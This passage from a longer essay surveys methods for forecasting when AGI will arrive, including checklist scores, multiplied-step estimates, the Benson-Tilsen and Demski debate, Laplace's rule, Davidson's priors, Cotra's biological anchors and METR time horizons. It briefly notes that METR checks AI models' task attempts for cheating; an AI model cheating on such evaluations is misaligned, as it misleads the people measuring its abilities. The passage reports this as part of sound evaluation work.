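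The one remaining gap is continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends. A person in a new job remembers on Friday what went wrong on Monday, but a model's internal settings stay fixed once developers release it. Developers compensate by letting models read very long records of earlier work, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this takes a lot of computing power and fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

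Simply extrapolating the score gives nearly the same date. It rose 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and at that pace it would pass 95% in about September 2028. But much of the rise came from adding image and sound to a model that had neither, which developers can do only once. The score for storing memories stayed at zero. *Continual Learning*, an essay on the same definition, draws the opposite conclusion from that zero, arguing that nobody can predict when AGI will arrive while progress on continual learning is too small to measure. A score of zero can't show whether the ability needs one more good idea or five, so Khoja's forecast rests mainly on his judgement that it needs one.

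By August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, but results on single tests show that at least one part of the profile has changed a lot. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that test reasoning about unfamiliar patterns, GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18%, depending on the version. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists GPT-5.5 at 85% in April 2026. Even a perfect reasoning score would have added only three points to GPT-5's total on the checklist, so a gain this large barely changes the total. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a newer version of the test, which uses games that require players to deal with novelty and ambiguity, plan ahead and adapt. The organisation has been looking for recurring mistakes in the models' recorded play.

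### Averages and weakest links

Adding up the scores lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could score 90% overall but zero on storing memories, and would then work like a brilliant person with amnesia. They recommend publishing the score for each ability as well as the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter way to combine the scores. For n abilities with scores s₁ to sₙ, it uses the generalised mean:

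AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. For example, a system that scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another has an ordinary average of 50, a geometric mean (the limit as p approaches 0) of 30, and a harmonic mean (p = −1) of 18. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (Fourati's figure for the ordinary average) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

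Penalising a missing ability is sensible, but the size of the penalty is rather arbitrary. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number and gets 16% for GPT-5. If an evaluator gave GPT-5 just 1% for storing memories, the geometric mean would rise to about 39%. Fourati also argues that 24% is realistic because it is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2. That now looks like weak support, because a later model quickly reached 85% on the same puzzles.

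Whichever average people use, the checklist measures distance to one particular milestone. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition leaves out the ability to act autonomously and doesn't say whether performing well when prompted is enough. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score doesn't directly predict automation, and that AI able to do all AI research by itself might come before or after AGI. A Superhuman AI Researcher might hear and draw poorly, but it is less clear that it could do without long-term memory, since research depends so much on learning from what failed last month.

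### Multiplying the steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, counted events instead of abilities. Their target was much more demanding than a high test score. AI would have to do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour, and companies would have to be using it on a large scale. They listed ten things that must happen by 2043 and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

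- Researchers invent the algorithms (60%).
- They find a way for AI to learn faster than people do (40%).
- Running costs fall below $25 an hour (16%).
- Companies develop cheap, capable robots and make them in large numbers (60%).
- Companies massively expand the production of chips and power (46%).
- None of five things delays AI past 2043: regulation (70%), caution prompted by AI itself (90%), war (70%), pandemics (90%) or a severe depression (95%).

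The product is

0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004

or 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that anyone who multiplies ten probabilities is almost bound to get a small number. Even if every step had a 90% chance, the product would be only 35%.

A small product is correct if every step is necessary and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Both conditions are easy to get wrong. Suppose there is an even chance that AI research in general goes well, and that each of five steps has a 90% chance if it does and a 30% chance if it doesn't. Each step then has a 60% chance overall. Multiplying the five 60% chances together gives 8%, but the true chance of getting all five is 30%, because the steps tend to succeed together.

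Conditional probabilities solve this problem if people estimate them well. In the example, success at the first step is evidence that research is going well, so the chance of the second rises to 75%. Given success at every earlier step, the chances of the remaining three are 84%, 88% and 89%, and multiplying all five gives the correct 30%. Forecasters who don't raise the later figures enough will get an answer that is too low. This mistake is easy to make because it is hard to imagine vividly a world in which several surprising things have already happened.

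The other error is to treat a step as necessary when there is a way round it. Very capable AI might manage with mediocre robots, for instance, or help to design better ones. If the five steps were independent and each had a 60% chance of success, the chance of completing them all would be 8%. An even chance of getting round any failure would raise the chance of passing each step to 80%, and the total to 33%.

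Progress on some steps can also make up for a lack of progress on others. If AI programs are unusually efficient, for example, the world needs fewer chips. The sum of five independent, symmetrical quantities is above its average half of the time, but all five are above their own averages only one time in 32. Someone who requires good luck at every step will miss many cases where very good luck at one step makes up for bad luck at another.

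Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the main objections. They say they described the steps generally enough to cover many routes, and that their only strong technical assumption is that the AI will run on silicon chips from conventional factories. Their cost estimate already combines a wide range of software needs with a range of hardware improvements. They also say their conditional probabilities differ greatly from the unconditional ones. For example, they assume that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than the world does today.

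They rightly point out that correlation can work in both directions. A country that sees a rival about to build AGI has more reason to start a war, and a government that sees mass unemployment coming has more reason to regulate. Progress on the software would therefore make some of the later steps less likely, so correcting for correlation won't always raise the final probability. However, in their calculation the risks of war and regulation together only halve that probability. The cost step alone divides it by six, and it depends on a very uncertain estimate of how much computation a human brain does.

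The 0.4% figure is also easy to misuse. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimates for the first two steps imply a 24% chance that researchers would have the algorithms and a fast way to train them by 2043, which is 60 times the headline figure. They also said that expensive or uneven AGI was much more likely by then, and that transformative AGI was rather likely by 2100. For anyone worried about automated AI research, the relevant odds depend on which of the ten steps it needs. It doesn't obviously need cheap robots or to run for $25 an hour.

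### The case for missing ideas

Benson-Tilsen, who doubts that rerunning evolution on computers would soon produce AGI, thinks the important missing pieces are ideas. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025) he debated this with Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher. Demski began by giving a roughly 50% chance that AI capable of improving itself without limit would arrive by about 2030. Benson-Tilsen thought there was less than a 4% chance that the kind of work AI companies were doing would lead to AGI by then. Demski admitted that his views depended on whom he had spoken to last, and ranged from expecting superintelligence in decades after talking to Benson-Tilsen to expecting it in less than ten years after talking to Kokotajlo.

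Benson-Tilsen set out his case in steps:

1. General intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas.
2. Computers don't contain these ideas by default, just as piles of steel don't happen to be bridges. Before looking at the evidence, we should therefore expect general intelligence to be a long way off.
3. There is no strong evidence that researchers have all or most of the ideas.
4. We should therefore remain fairly uninformed about when it will arrive, while leaning somewhat towards earlier dates because of what AI can already do.
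5. An uninformed forecast spreads its probability over many years, so most of it falls a long way off.

Demski accepted the first step but thought the ideas would be easier to find. He didn't think the second step's conclusion followed, since the same reasoning would have made bridges seem far off even while engineers were building them. On the third, he pointed out that he could talk to his computer much as he would to a person, which most people would once have taken as strong evidence that researchers had the main ideas.

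Benson-Tilsen calls his answer to this the "missing update". He argues in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* that people were right to conclude from language models that AI had become surprisingly general, but that they should also have concluded that conversation requires less general intelligence than they had thought. In the debate, he compared Demski to someone who sees carriages go from one horse to two, four and eight, and predicts that horses will soon be pulling skyscrapers. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but only after people invented several other things.

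*Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* also criticises two common reasons for expecting AGI soon. One is that nothing is blocking it any more. Benson-Tilsen replies that a lack of obstacles isn't enough to keep a bridge up, because someone has to work out how it will carry the load. The "nothing is blocking it" argument suits animal breeders, who start with a stock that already works, better than it suits AI researchers.

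Other people say "we just need X", where X might be memory, self-play or continual learning. Benson-Tilsen objects that a working example of X may be far from the powerful, general version they have in mind. This objection applies to Khoja's forecast, in which X is continual learning. A company could release a model that remembers its users' preferences and past projects and scores well on a memory test, but can't rethink a subject as it learns more. So the first product sold as continual learning may not fill the gap.

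Mateusz, who attended an earlier live debate between the two, compared the problem to whack-a-mole. Whenever Benson-Tilsen named something that language models couldn't do, Demski could think of a plausible way to fix it. But after enough rounds, Mateusz argued, Demski should expect more obstacles that nobody had named. On this view, no one should be confident that superintelligence will arrive soon unless they understand intelligence well enough to identify all the obstacles in advance.

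Demski replied that this argument is much stronger for AI safety than for capabilities. With superintelligent AI, the first safety problem that people miss could kill everyone. Capability researchers whose idea fails can try another, so they are playing whack-a-mole "with infinite retries". He added that AI wouldn't need to overcome every obstacle first, because if it became good enough at the work that goes into AI research, it could help with the rest.

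Unlimited retries are a good reason to think researchers will eventually succeed, but a forecast also needs a date. If ten obstacles remain and each takes a year, success takes ten years however many retries are allowed. Demski also believed that spending on computing power couldn't keep growing at the same rate after about 2030, and that the yearly chance of success would then fall sharply. Large-scale retries would become scarcer, so his own argument implies something like a deadline for researchers.

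The debate changed Demski's mind somewhat. He counted two major shifts in how companies trained language models, one behind ChatGPT in 2022 and the other behind reasoning models in 2024. At that rate, there would be time for only one or two more before AI assistants began to speed up research substantially. Superintelligence before 2030 would require those shifts to be enough, or scaling alone to produce it before the money ran out. He lowered his probability to about 30%.

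They came closest to a shared crux when they discussed what training data contains. Benson-Tilsen thinks people publish their finished thoughts and leave out the false starts and small mental habits that led to them, so a model trained on writing gets no examples of how discovery works. Demski thinks models can learn enough of these habits, particularly when developers train them on problems whose answers a computer can check. As evidence that models don't need so much data, he cited the BabyLM challenge, in which researchers trained models on roughly as much language as a person encounters and matched GPT-2, a 2019 model. Benson-Tilsen thought this mainly showed how much worse such models were than current ones.

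### The arithmetic of waiting for ideas

*Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* suggests modelling the wait with Erlang distributions. An Erlang distribution describes how long it takes for a given number of random events to happen. If ideas arrive at an average rate of λ a year, independently of each other, the chance of having at least k of them within t years is

P = 1 − e^(−λt) × [1 + λt + (λt)²/2! + … + (λt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

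The part after the minus sign is the chance of getting fewer than k ideas. Suppose one idea arrives every five years on average and the forecast covers ten years, so λt is 2. If AGI needs only one more idea, the chance of not getting it is e⁻², or about 14%, which leaves an 86% chance of success. The chance of success falls to 32% if AGI needs three ideas and to 2% if it needs six.

A forecaster who doesn't know how many ideas are missing can average the results. With equal weights on one, three and six missing ideas, the average chance is 40%. Most of that comes from the case in which only one idea is missing. Only the three-idea case, if any, has a similarly moderate chance by itself.

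| Ideas still needed | Chance within ten years, one idea every five years | Chance within ten years, one idea every two and a half years |
|---|---|---|
| One | 86% | 98% |
| Three | 32% | 76% |
| Six | 2% | 21% |
| Equal weights on all three | 40% | 65% |

In the last column, ideas arrive twice as fast. Benson-Tilsen accepts that AI could speed up the search for the ideas that matter, but doubts it would more than double the pace. Doubling the pace for the whole ten years raises the average from 40% to 65%. Moving from six missing ideas to one raises the chance from 2% to 86%, so a forecaster who is unsure about both should worry more about the number of missing ideas than about the pace.

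The model assumes that the ideas come one after another, which fits Benson-Tilsen's view that many insights have to wait for earlier ones. If researchers already knew what they were looking for, separate teams could search at the same time. With three teams, each looking for one idea that takes five years on average, the chance that all succeed within ten years is 65%, compared with 32% if the ideas had to come one after another. With six teams and six ideas, the chance is 42% compared with 2%. A list of known problems, like Khoja's, therefore supports a more optimistic forecast than the same number of problems that nobody can yet describe.

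Lists can also overstate what is missing. *unsolved research problems on the road to agi* includes both hierarchical planning and continual learning. It illustrates hierarchical planning with making a sandwich, which includes getting bread, which includes walking to the kitchen. AI now completes software tasks that have many nested subtasks and take skilled people many hours, so hierarchical planning is a much smaller gap than it was, while continual learning remains a problem. Benson-Tilsen's missing ideas are harder to cross off because he doesn't claim to know what they are. Before the debate, he roughly forecast a 3% to 10% chance of AGI in the next 10 to 15 years, with a median around 2075.

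### Testing the claim about originality

In the 2025 debate, both men agreed that language models did badly on truly new problems. Demski had asked models to prove new theorems, and the proofs usually looked plausible but contained a basic error, often assuming the conclusion. He found that newer models still made these errors, but the errors were harder to spot.

Other results were more favourable to AI. Khoja and Hiscott report that by October 2025 the best language models, given hours to think, could score well enough for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Olympiad's problems are new each year and require full proofs.

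The jump in ARC-AGI-2 scores from at most about 18% for GPT-5 to 85% for GPT-5.5 supports the same conclusion, because those puzzles are meant to be unlike anything in the training data.

These results count against the claim that AI's reasoning fails whenever a problem is new. They are weaker evidence that AI can originate ideas. Benson-Tilsen distinguishes between having an idea yourself and copying it, and by his definition anyone who has a new idea must have originated it. A defender of his view could say that the solutions combine old ideas ingeniously but contain no new ideas of the important kind.

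This is plausible for olympiad problems, since the people who set them already know a solution. But human mathematicians also build on earlier work, and every theorem follows from the axioms. Demski worried in 2025 that people would keep redefining creativity as whatever AI couldn't yet do. One way to guard against this is to check whether mathematicians use methods from AI's proofs to solve other problems, as they do with good new ideas from people.

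Benson-Tilsen had also made some more specific predictions. He thought that language models probably wouldn't, within a few years:

- come up with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting and relevant as their own
- do insightful science on their own
- match the models of the time after training on 300 times less data

Contests and puzzles are a poor test of the first two predictions, because someone else has chosen the problems and stated them precisely. They have no bearing on the third.

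Someone who argues that ideas are still missing can also point out that mathematics suits AI unusually well. A proof checker rejects every wrong proof, so a system can keep trying without accepting a wrong answer. This is the clearest case of Demski's game with infinite retries. AI research has some of the same advantage, because researchers can run an experiment and see whether the model improved. But large experiments are slow and expensive, no checker can determine which questions are worth asking, and AI's judgement is still weaker on work that is hard to score.

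The Erlang example shows how much evidence of this kind should change a forecast. Equal weights on one, three and six missing ideas gave a 40% chance of success within ten years. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI had a 60% chance of getting results like these if one idea was missing, 40% if three were and 20% if six were. The weights become 50%, 33% and 17%, and the chance of success rises to 54%. Someone who thinks the results were equally likely in all three cases, because the missing ideas have little to do with contests and puzzles, should stay at 40%.

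Benson-Tilsen's prediction about data would be a better test of his view. He later said that requiring 300 times less data might be too weak, and restated the requirement in terms of books. He doubts that a language model trained on ten times as many books as a well-read person reads by the age of 40 could match the leading models of 2025. If one did, he could no longer explain its abilities by the amount of human writing it had absorbed, and the case for several missing ideas would be much weaker.

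## Starting from base rates and resource requirements

A forecaster can set a starting probability, or prior, with much less theory about what intelligence requires than it takes to count the missing pieces. One method uses little more than the number of years people have tried and failed to build AGI. Another estimates how much computation AGI might take and when a developer could afford it.

### Laplace's rule of succession

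The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. His reasoning applies equally to a run of failures.

Treat each year of AI research as a trial with the same unknown chance p of producing AGI, and suppose that at the start every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For any particular p, the chance that n trials in a row all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The average of this over all values of p is

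∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

By the same reasoning, the chance that n + m trials all fail is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing this by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance that the next m trials fail when n have failed already, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of success somewhere in the next m trials is therefore

m/(n + m + 1)

Historians usually date AI research from a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College, so there have been about 70 years without AGI. The chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%. The cumulative chance reaches 50% in 2097.

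That answer depends heavily on when the counting starts. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, examines the method in detail and discusses several possible start dates. Laplace's rule gives very different results today for each of them.

| Start of the count | Failed years | Chance of AGI in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable | 26 | 27% |
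| 1956, the Dartmouth meeting | 70 | 12% |
| 1945, the first digital computer | 81 | 11% |
| 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent thought in symbols | 376 | 3% |
| 5000 BC, if AI continues an ancient effort to automate work | 7,025 | 0.1% |

Counting trials in months instead of years hardly changes the estimate, since 120/961 is still about 12%, but counting them by the amount of research done can change it a great deal. If researchers did as much work in the next ten years as in the previous 70, there would be as many future trials as past ones, and the chance would be about 50%. When Davidson applied Laplace's rule from 2020, he got a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 with calendar years as trials and 71% with researcher-years.

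The worst problem with Laplace's rule is its starting assumption that every value of p is equally likely. The average is then one half, so the rule implies that the Dartmouth researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. A forecast that begins so high is still too high after 70 failures. Davidson compares this to someone who sees a building that has stood for a month and guesses that it will stand for one more. Most buildings last much longer than that, just as most ambitious research projects take much longer than a year.

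### Semi-informative priors

Davidson replaced the 50% with a first-trial probability that the forecaster chooses by looking at comparable projects. He calls the result a semi-informative prior. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, his standard version gives

P(success in the next m trials) = m/(N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule sets N to 2, which gives a 12% chance of AGI in the ten years after 70 years of failure. If N is 300, the chance is 2.6%.

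Davidson based his choice of N on four comparisons:

- He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list contained only successes, he adjusted for that and got a cautious estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50.
- Technologies that transform work and society have been very rare. If there have been two, the yearly chance of AGI should be below about 1/130.
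- Scientists are trying to build perhaps ten transformative technologies now. A figure much above 1/100 for each would predict an implausible number of successes per decade.
- Mathematicians resolve about one in 170 notable open conjectures a year. Davidson had the best data for this comparison but thought it the least relevant.

He called all four arguments fairly weak. He settled on 1/300, with a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

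If the yearly chance of AGI was 1/300 to begin with, 70 years of failure reduce it only to 1/370, a smaller drop than many people expect. Someone who gives AGI a very low chance in the next decade is therefore mostly relying on a belief that it was always going to take centuries, and should be ready to defend that belief. Failure lowers optimistic estimates more. If a forecaster in 1956 had given equal weight to first-year chances of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000, the weight on 1/10 would have fallen from 33% to 7% by 2020.

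Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in total researcher-years, and as a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system. Both inputs were growing quickly, so the years to 2036 would contain an unusually large number of trials.

| What counts as a trial | Low estimate for 2036 | Central estimate | High estimate | High estimate, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
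| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

He combined the versions, with some weight on the possibility that AGI is impossible, and got an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Other inputs he found plausible gave anything from 1% to 18%. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2100 was only 20%.

Assuming that AGI needs many separate advances can raise the method's estimate. When Davidson split AGI into 100 independent parts and kept the chance of success in the first century the same, the calendar-year estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 6.9%. Needing many parts makes early success much less likely, which moves probability into later decades. The method doesn't assume anything about how many parts are still missing, so a forecaster who claims to know that most of them are missing has gone beyond the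 prior.

Davidson acknowledged that the method ignores how capable current systems are and how quickly they are improving, which some people would consider the most important evidence. He also noted that it can't represent a belief that AGI will almost certainly arrive before some particular point, and that it isn't sensitive to small changes in the definition of AGI. He thought its near-term figures were too high, because AI in 2021 was obviously far from AGI.

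### Biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much computation transformative AI would need. She took the human brain as an existence proof, estimated how much computation had gone into producing it, and used these estimates as "biological anchors". She measured computation in FLOPs, each of which is a single arithmetic operation.

Researchers can define the computation that produced a human brain in several ways, which give enormously different answers. Epoch AI, a research group, summarised Cotra's choices in 2022.

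| Anchor | What training the AI would take | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like processing power, with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
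| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within weeks or years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Everything animal nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The last 10% of the weight covers the possibility that all of these are much too low.

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and takes about 10⁹ seconds to mature, it uses about 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. Cotra adjusted this estimate sharply upward, partly because engineers rarely match nature's efficiency and partly because systems at the time were already close to that level without being transformative. Google's PaLM model passed the original 10²⁴ figure in 2022, using 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

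The neural-network anchors depend on the horizon, which is how long a learner has to wait to find out whether it did well. *Biological Anchors*, an Astral Codex Ten post explaining the report, contrasts a slot machine, where the wait is about a second, with starting a company, where it might be ten years. Cotra estimated that a brain-sized network would have about 10¹⁵ adjustable numbers and would take about H × 10³⁰ FLOP to train, where H is the horizon in seconds. A horizon of 30,000 seconds, roughly a working day, gives the 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in the table.

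To turn a requirement into a date, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training run would eventually double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy. From these assumptions she calculated about an 8% chance that someone could afford the required training run by 2030, rising to 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

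### Whether the anchors tell us anything

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued that no anchor of this kind could work. He pointed to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that a brain performs 10¹³ operations a second and predicted human-level AI in about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to be that fast. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI didn't follow.

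Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge. We have good graphs only for the first of these. Evolution worked so differently from engineers that the amount of computation it used to produce us is almost no guide to how much they will need. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when we can supply a computer with 20 watts. We know enough about how brains and chips use energy to see that this is silly. Yudkowsky thinks that if we knew as much about how they use computation, forecasts based on biological computation would look equally silly.

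He also thought the errors would mostly be in one direction. Knowledge accumulates, so the computation needed to build AGI with the best known methods should keep falling, perhaps in sudden jumps that no smooth trend captures. He thought Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, applied to the past, implied that researchers using only the methods of 2006 could have built a program that played professional-level Go with just 8 to 16 times as much computation as AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players, which he found hard to believe.

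In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepted much of the criticism but still found the anchors useful. He agreed that developers almost certainly wouldn't build transformative AI with the brute-force training in Cotra's model, and that computation probably wasn't the only obstacle. But he argued that if a crude method would work with enough computation, someone will probably have used it or found something cheaper by the time that much computation is affordable. He thought this supported a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060 and a two-in-three chance by 2100, and made it hard to defend a probability below 10% by 2036.

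This answers the comparison with 20 watts fairly well, because nobody has a method that turns watts into intelligence, while researchers have measured how AI performance improves with computation. But it assumes that the crude method would work. Yudkowsky suspected that if developers scaled up the design of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, its performance would level off not very far above GPT-3's. Models descended from that design have far surpassed GPT-3, although their developers also changed how they train them. The evidence so far favours Karnofsky, but it can't show that the design will reach AGI.

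### Which numbers were wrong

By February 2026, when the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's median of about 2050 looked too late. He thought she had been right to treat progress as a matter of growing computation, and had predicted spending and chip prices fairly well. Her biggest mistake was assuming that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the figure was closer to 200%.

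Cotra's main source was a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a fixed result fell 44-fold in seven years. She assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower than that, and warned that she had spent less time on this number than on any other major part of the model. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones where researchers have already found most of the savings.

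A simplified calculation shows the effect on the date. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so the medium-horizon requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ was 11 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) away in 2020. According to Alexander, Cotra expected effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computation, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach the requirement in about 20 years, in 2040. Her own median was later because she expected growth to slow and gave weight to larger requirements. Measured growth was 10.7-fold a year, which would reach the requirement in less than 11 years, around the beginning of 2031. Davidson's later version of the model had a median of 2043, but the analyst John Crox got 2030 when he put the measured growth rates into it.

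Yudkowsky was right to doubt the algorithm estimate and right about the direction of its error. But he also expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant, and Alexander argues that this hasn't happened. Some critics reply that the reasoning models of 2024, which perform better when they compute for longer before answering, changed the relationship between training and performance that Cotra relied on.

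Alexander's review is better evidence about the pace of progress than about the distance to AGI. We can compare a forecast growth rate with the measured one, but a requirement of 10³⁴ FLOP can't be checked until AGI exists. Alexander says the anchors fit how far AI still seems to have to go, but this is only an impression. The corrected date of 2030 also matches what many forecasters already believed, which makes it easy to trust too much.

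Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance that advanced AI would arrive as early as many forecasters now expect. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had pointed out one reason, which is that the model used single values for the growth of algorithmic efficiency and the fall in computing prices when it should have used ranges. The forecast looked cautious because its anchors were spread very widely, but it included no uncertainty about the number that mattered most.

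### The argument from growing inputs

Carl Shulman argues from the growth of computation without relying on any one anchor. Benson-Tilsen's essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* quotes an interview in which Shulman says that developers are scaling up computation about four times as fast as they did for most of AI's history. If we don't know how much computation AGI needs, we are more likely to reach the right amount while we are trying many new amounts. Developers can test far more possibilities in a decade when computation grows a millionfold than in one when it grows tenfold.

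Suppose the computation needed for advanced AI is equally likely to lie in any of the next 12 orders of magnitude, and that available computation grows 4.5-fold a year. Each year then covers about 0.65 orders of magnitude (log₁₀ 4.5), so five years cover about 3.3, or 27% of the range. If computation grew by only a quarter as many orders of magnitude a year, five years would cover 7%.

According to the figures in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, training compute grew about 3.6-fold a year from 2020 to 2025, somewhat slower than in the example. That rate lowers the five-year chance to 23%. If the range refers to effective compute, which also counts better algorithms, growth is 10.7-fold a year and the chance is 43%. A forecaster has to decide whether the range describes training compute or effective compute, because that choice changes the estimate more than the difference between 3.6-fold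 and 4.5-fold growth does.

Unlike Laplace's rule, this method makes AGI more likely in the next few years each time an attempt fails. If five years at 4.5-fold growth pass without success, only 8.7 of the 12 orders of magnitude remain, and the next five years cover 37% of them. The probability rises because the forecaster has assumed that the computation needed for AGI must fall within the range. Davidson ran a similar calculation, with a range extending to the evolution anchor and a 20% chance that even this wouldn't be enough. It gave a 15% chance of AGI by 2036 if spending on computation grew slowly and 29% if it grew quickly, which was higher than most of his other results. He thought this approach made more sense than his own for someone who is confident about the top of the range.

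The argument also fits Demski's view that the yearly chance will fall once spending on computation grows more slowly, since each year will then cover less of the range.

Benson-Tilsen's main objection is that the argument works only if every input that AGI needs is growing. He thinks the number of people looking for the missing ideas has grown only a little, because many new researchers mainly extend existing methods. Adding people also can't do much to speed up ideas that have to come one after another. Karnofsky mentions that suitable training may also be in short supply, because an AI can learn a difficult job by trial and error only if someone finds a way to give it a huge number of attempts.

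To add this objection to the example, suppose there is an even chance that computation is the only thing missing. Otherwise, AGI also needs an idea that has a 20% chance of arriving within five years. The probability in that second case is 20% of 27%, or about 5%, and the average of the two cases is 16%. So the objection can lower the estimate a lot without making it negligible. To reach a very low estimate, someone would have to be fairly confident that an important input is missing and growing slowly.

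### Using a prior once there is direct evidence

Davidson asked his readers to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only a yearly report on the resources going into AI and whether AGI had arrived. Nobody is in that position now, so forecasters should update the prior based on what they have seen current systems do.

The usual way to update a prior probability is to convert it to odds and multiply by how much more likely the evidence would be if AGI were coming by the date in question than if it weren't. Suppose someone judges that recent AI progress is 20 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. Davidson's low, central and high estimates of 1%, 8% and 18% then become 17%, 63% and 81%, so the choice of prior still matters a lot. If the evidence were 500 times as likely, the results would be 83%, 98% and 99%, and there would be little point in arguing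 about the prior.

Stating a prior can reveal a hidden disagreement. Two people who look at the same test results and come away with estimates of 17% and 81% may agree about the results and differ only about how hard AGI seemed beforehand. A prior also keeps people from overreacting to weak evidence. But someone who uses Davidson's computation-based prior has already included the rapid growth of computation, so raising the estimate because data centres are getting bigger would count the same evidence twice.

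One sign that a prior is no longer useful is that it moves the wrong way as evidence comes in. Davidson calculated that if AGI hadn't arrived by 2025, his estimate for 2036 would drop from 8% to 4.6%. Part of that drop is reasonable, since five of the 16 years had passed. But during those five years AI went from GPT-3 to systems that could do hours of skilled software work, and the method counted each year as another failure.

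A measurable assumption may also be badly wrong. At 3.6-fold growth a year, effective compute would have grown about 47-fold in three years, but at the measured rate it grew about 1,200-fold. Someone who compared those figures each year would have had good reason to revise the 2050 forecast long before 2026. Cotra moved her own median to about 2040 in 2022.

The hardest sign to notice is how people defend the number. Yudkowsky invented a character called Humbali who insists that everyone should centre their forecasts on Moravec's date because it is the only base rate available. When that date fails, Humbali adopts the next biological estimate and defends it just as firmly. He will widen the range around his number but never asks whether the number has anything to do with AGI. A forecaster can avoid this by writing down, before the results come in, what would make them abandon the prior altogether.

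## Measuring present systems and extrapolating the trend

Priors leave out what AI systems can already do. The best-known measure of current ability is the time horizon, which METR defines as the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. Forecasters plot it against each model's release date, fit a line and see when it reaches their milestone. The calculation is easy, but deciding what the points mean and what endpoint to choose is much harder.

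### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure because it was hard to tell from benchmark scores, which are results on standard tests, what a model could do in practice. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

1. METR collects over a hundred self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
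2. It pays skilled professionals to do them as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours.) Where it has no reliable timings, it mostly uses expert estimates.
3. It gives the AI model tools and six separate attempts at each task, and checks the attempts for cheating.
4. It fits a curve for how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
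5. It reads off the length at which that chance is 50%.

One way to write the curve is

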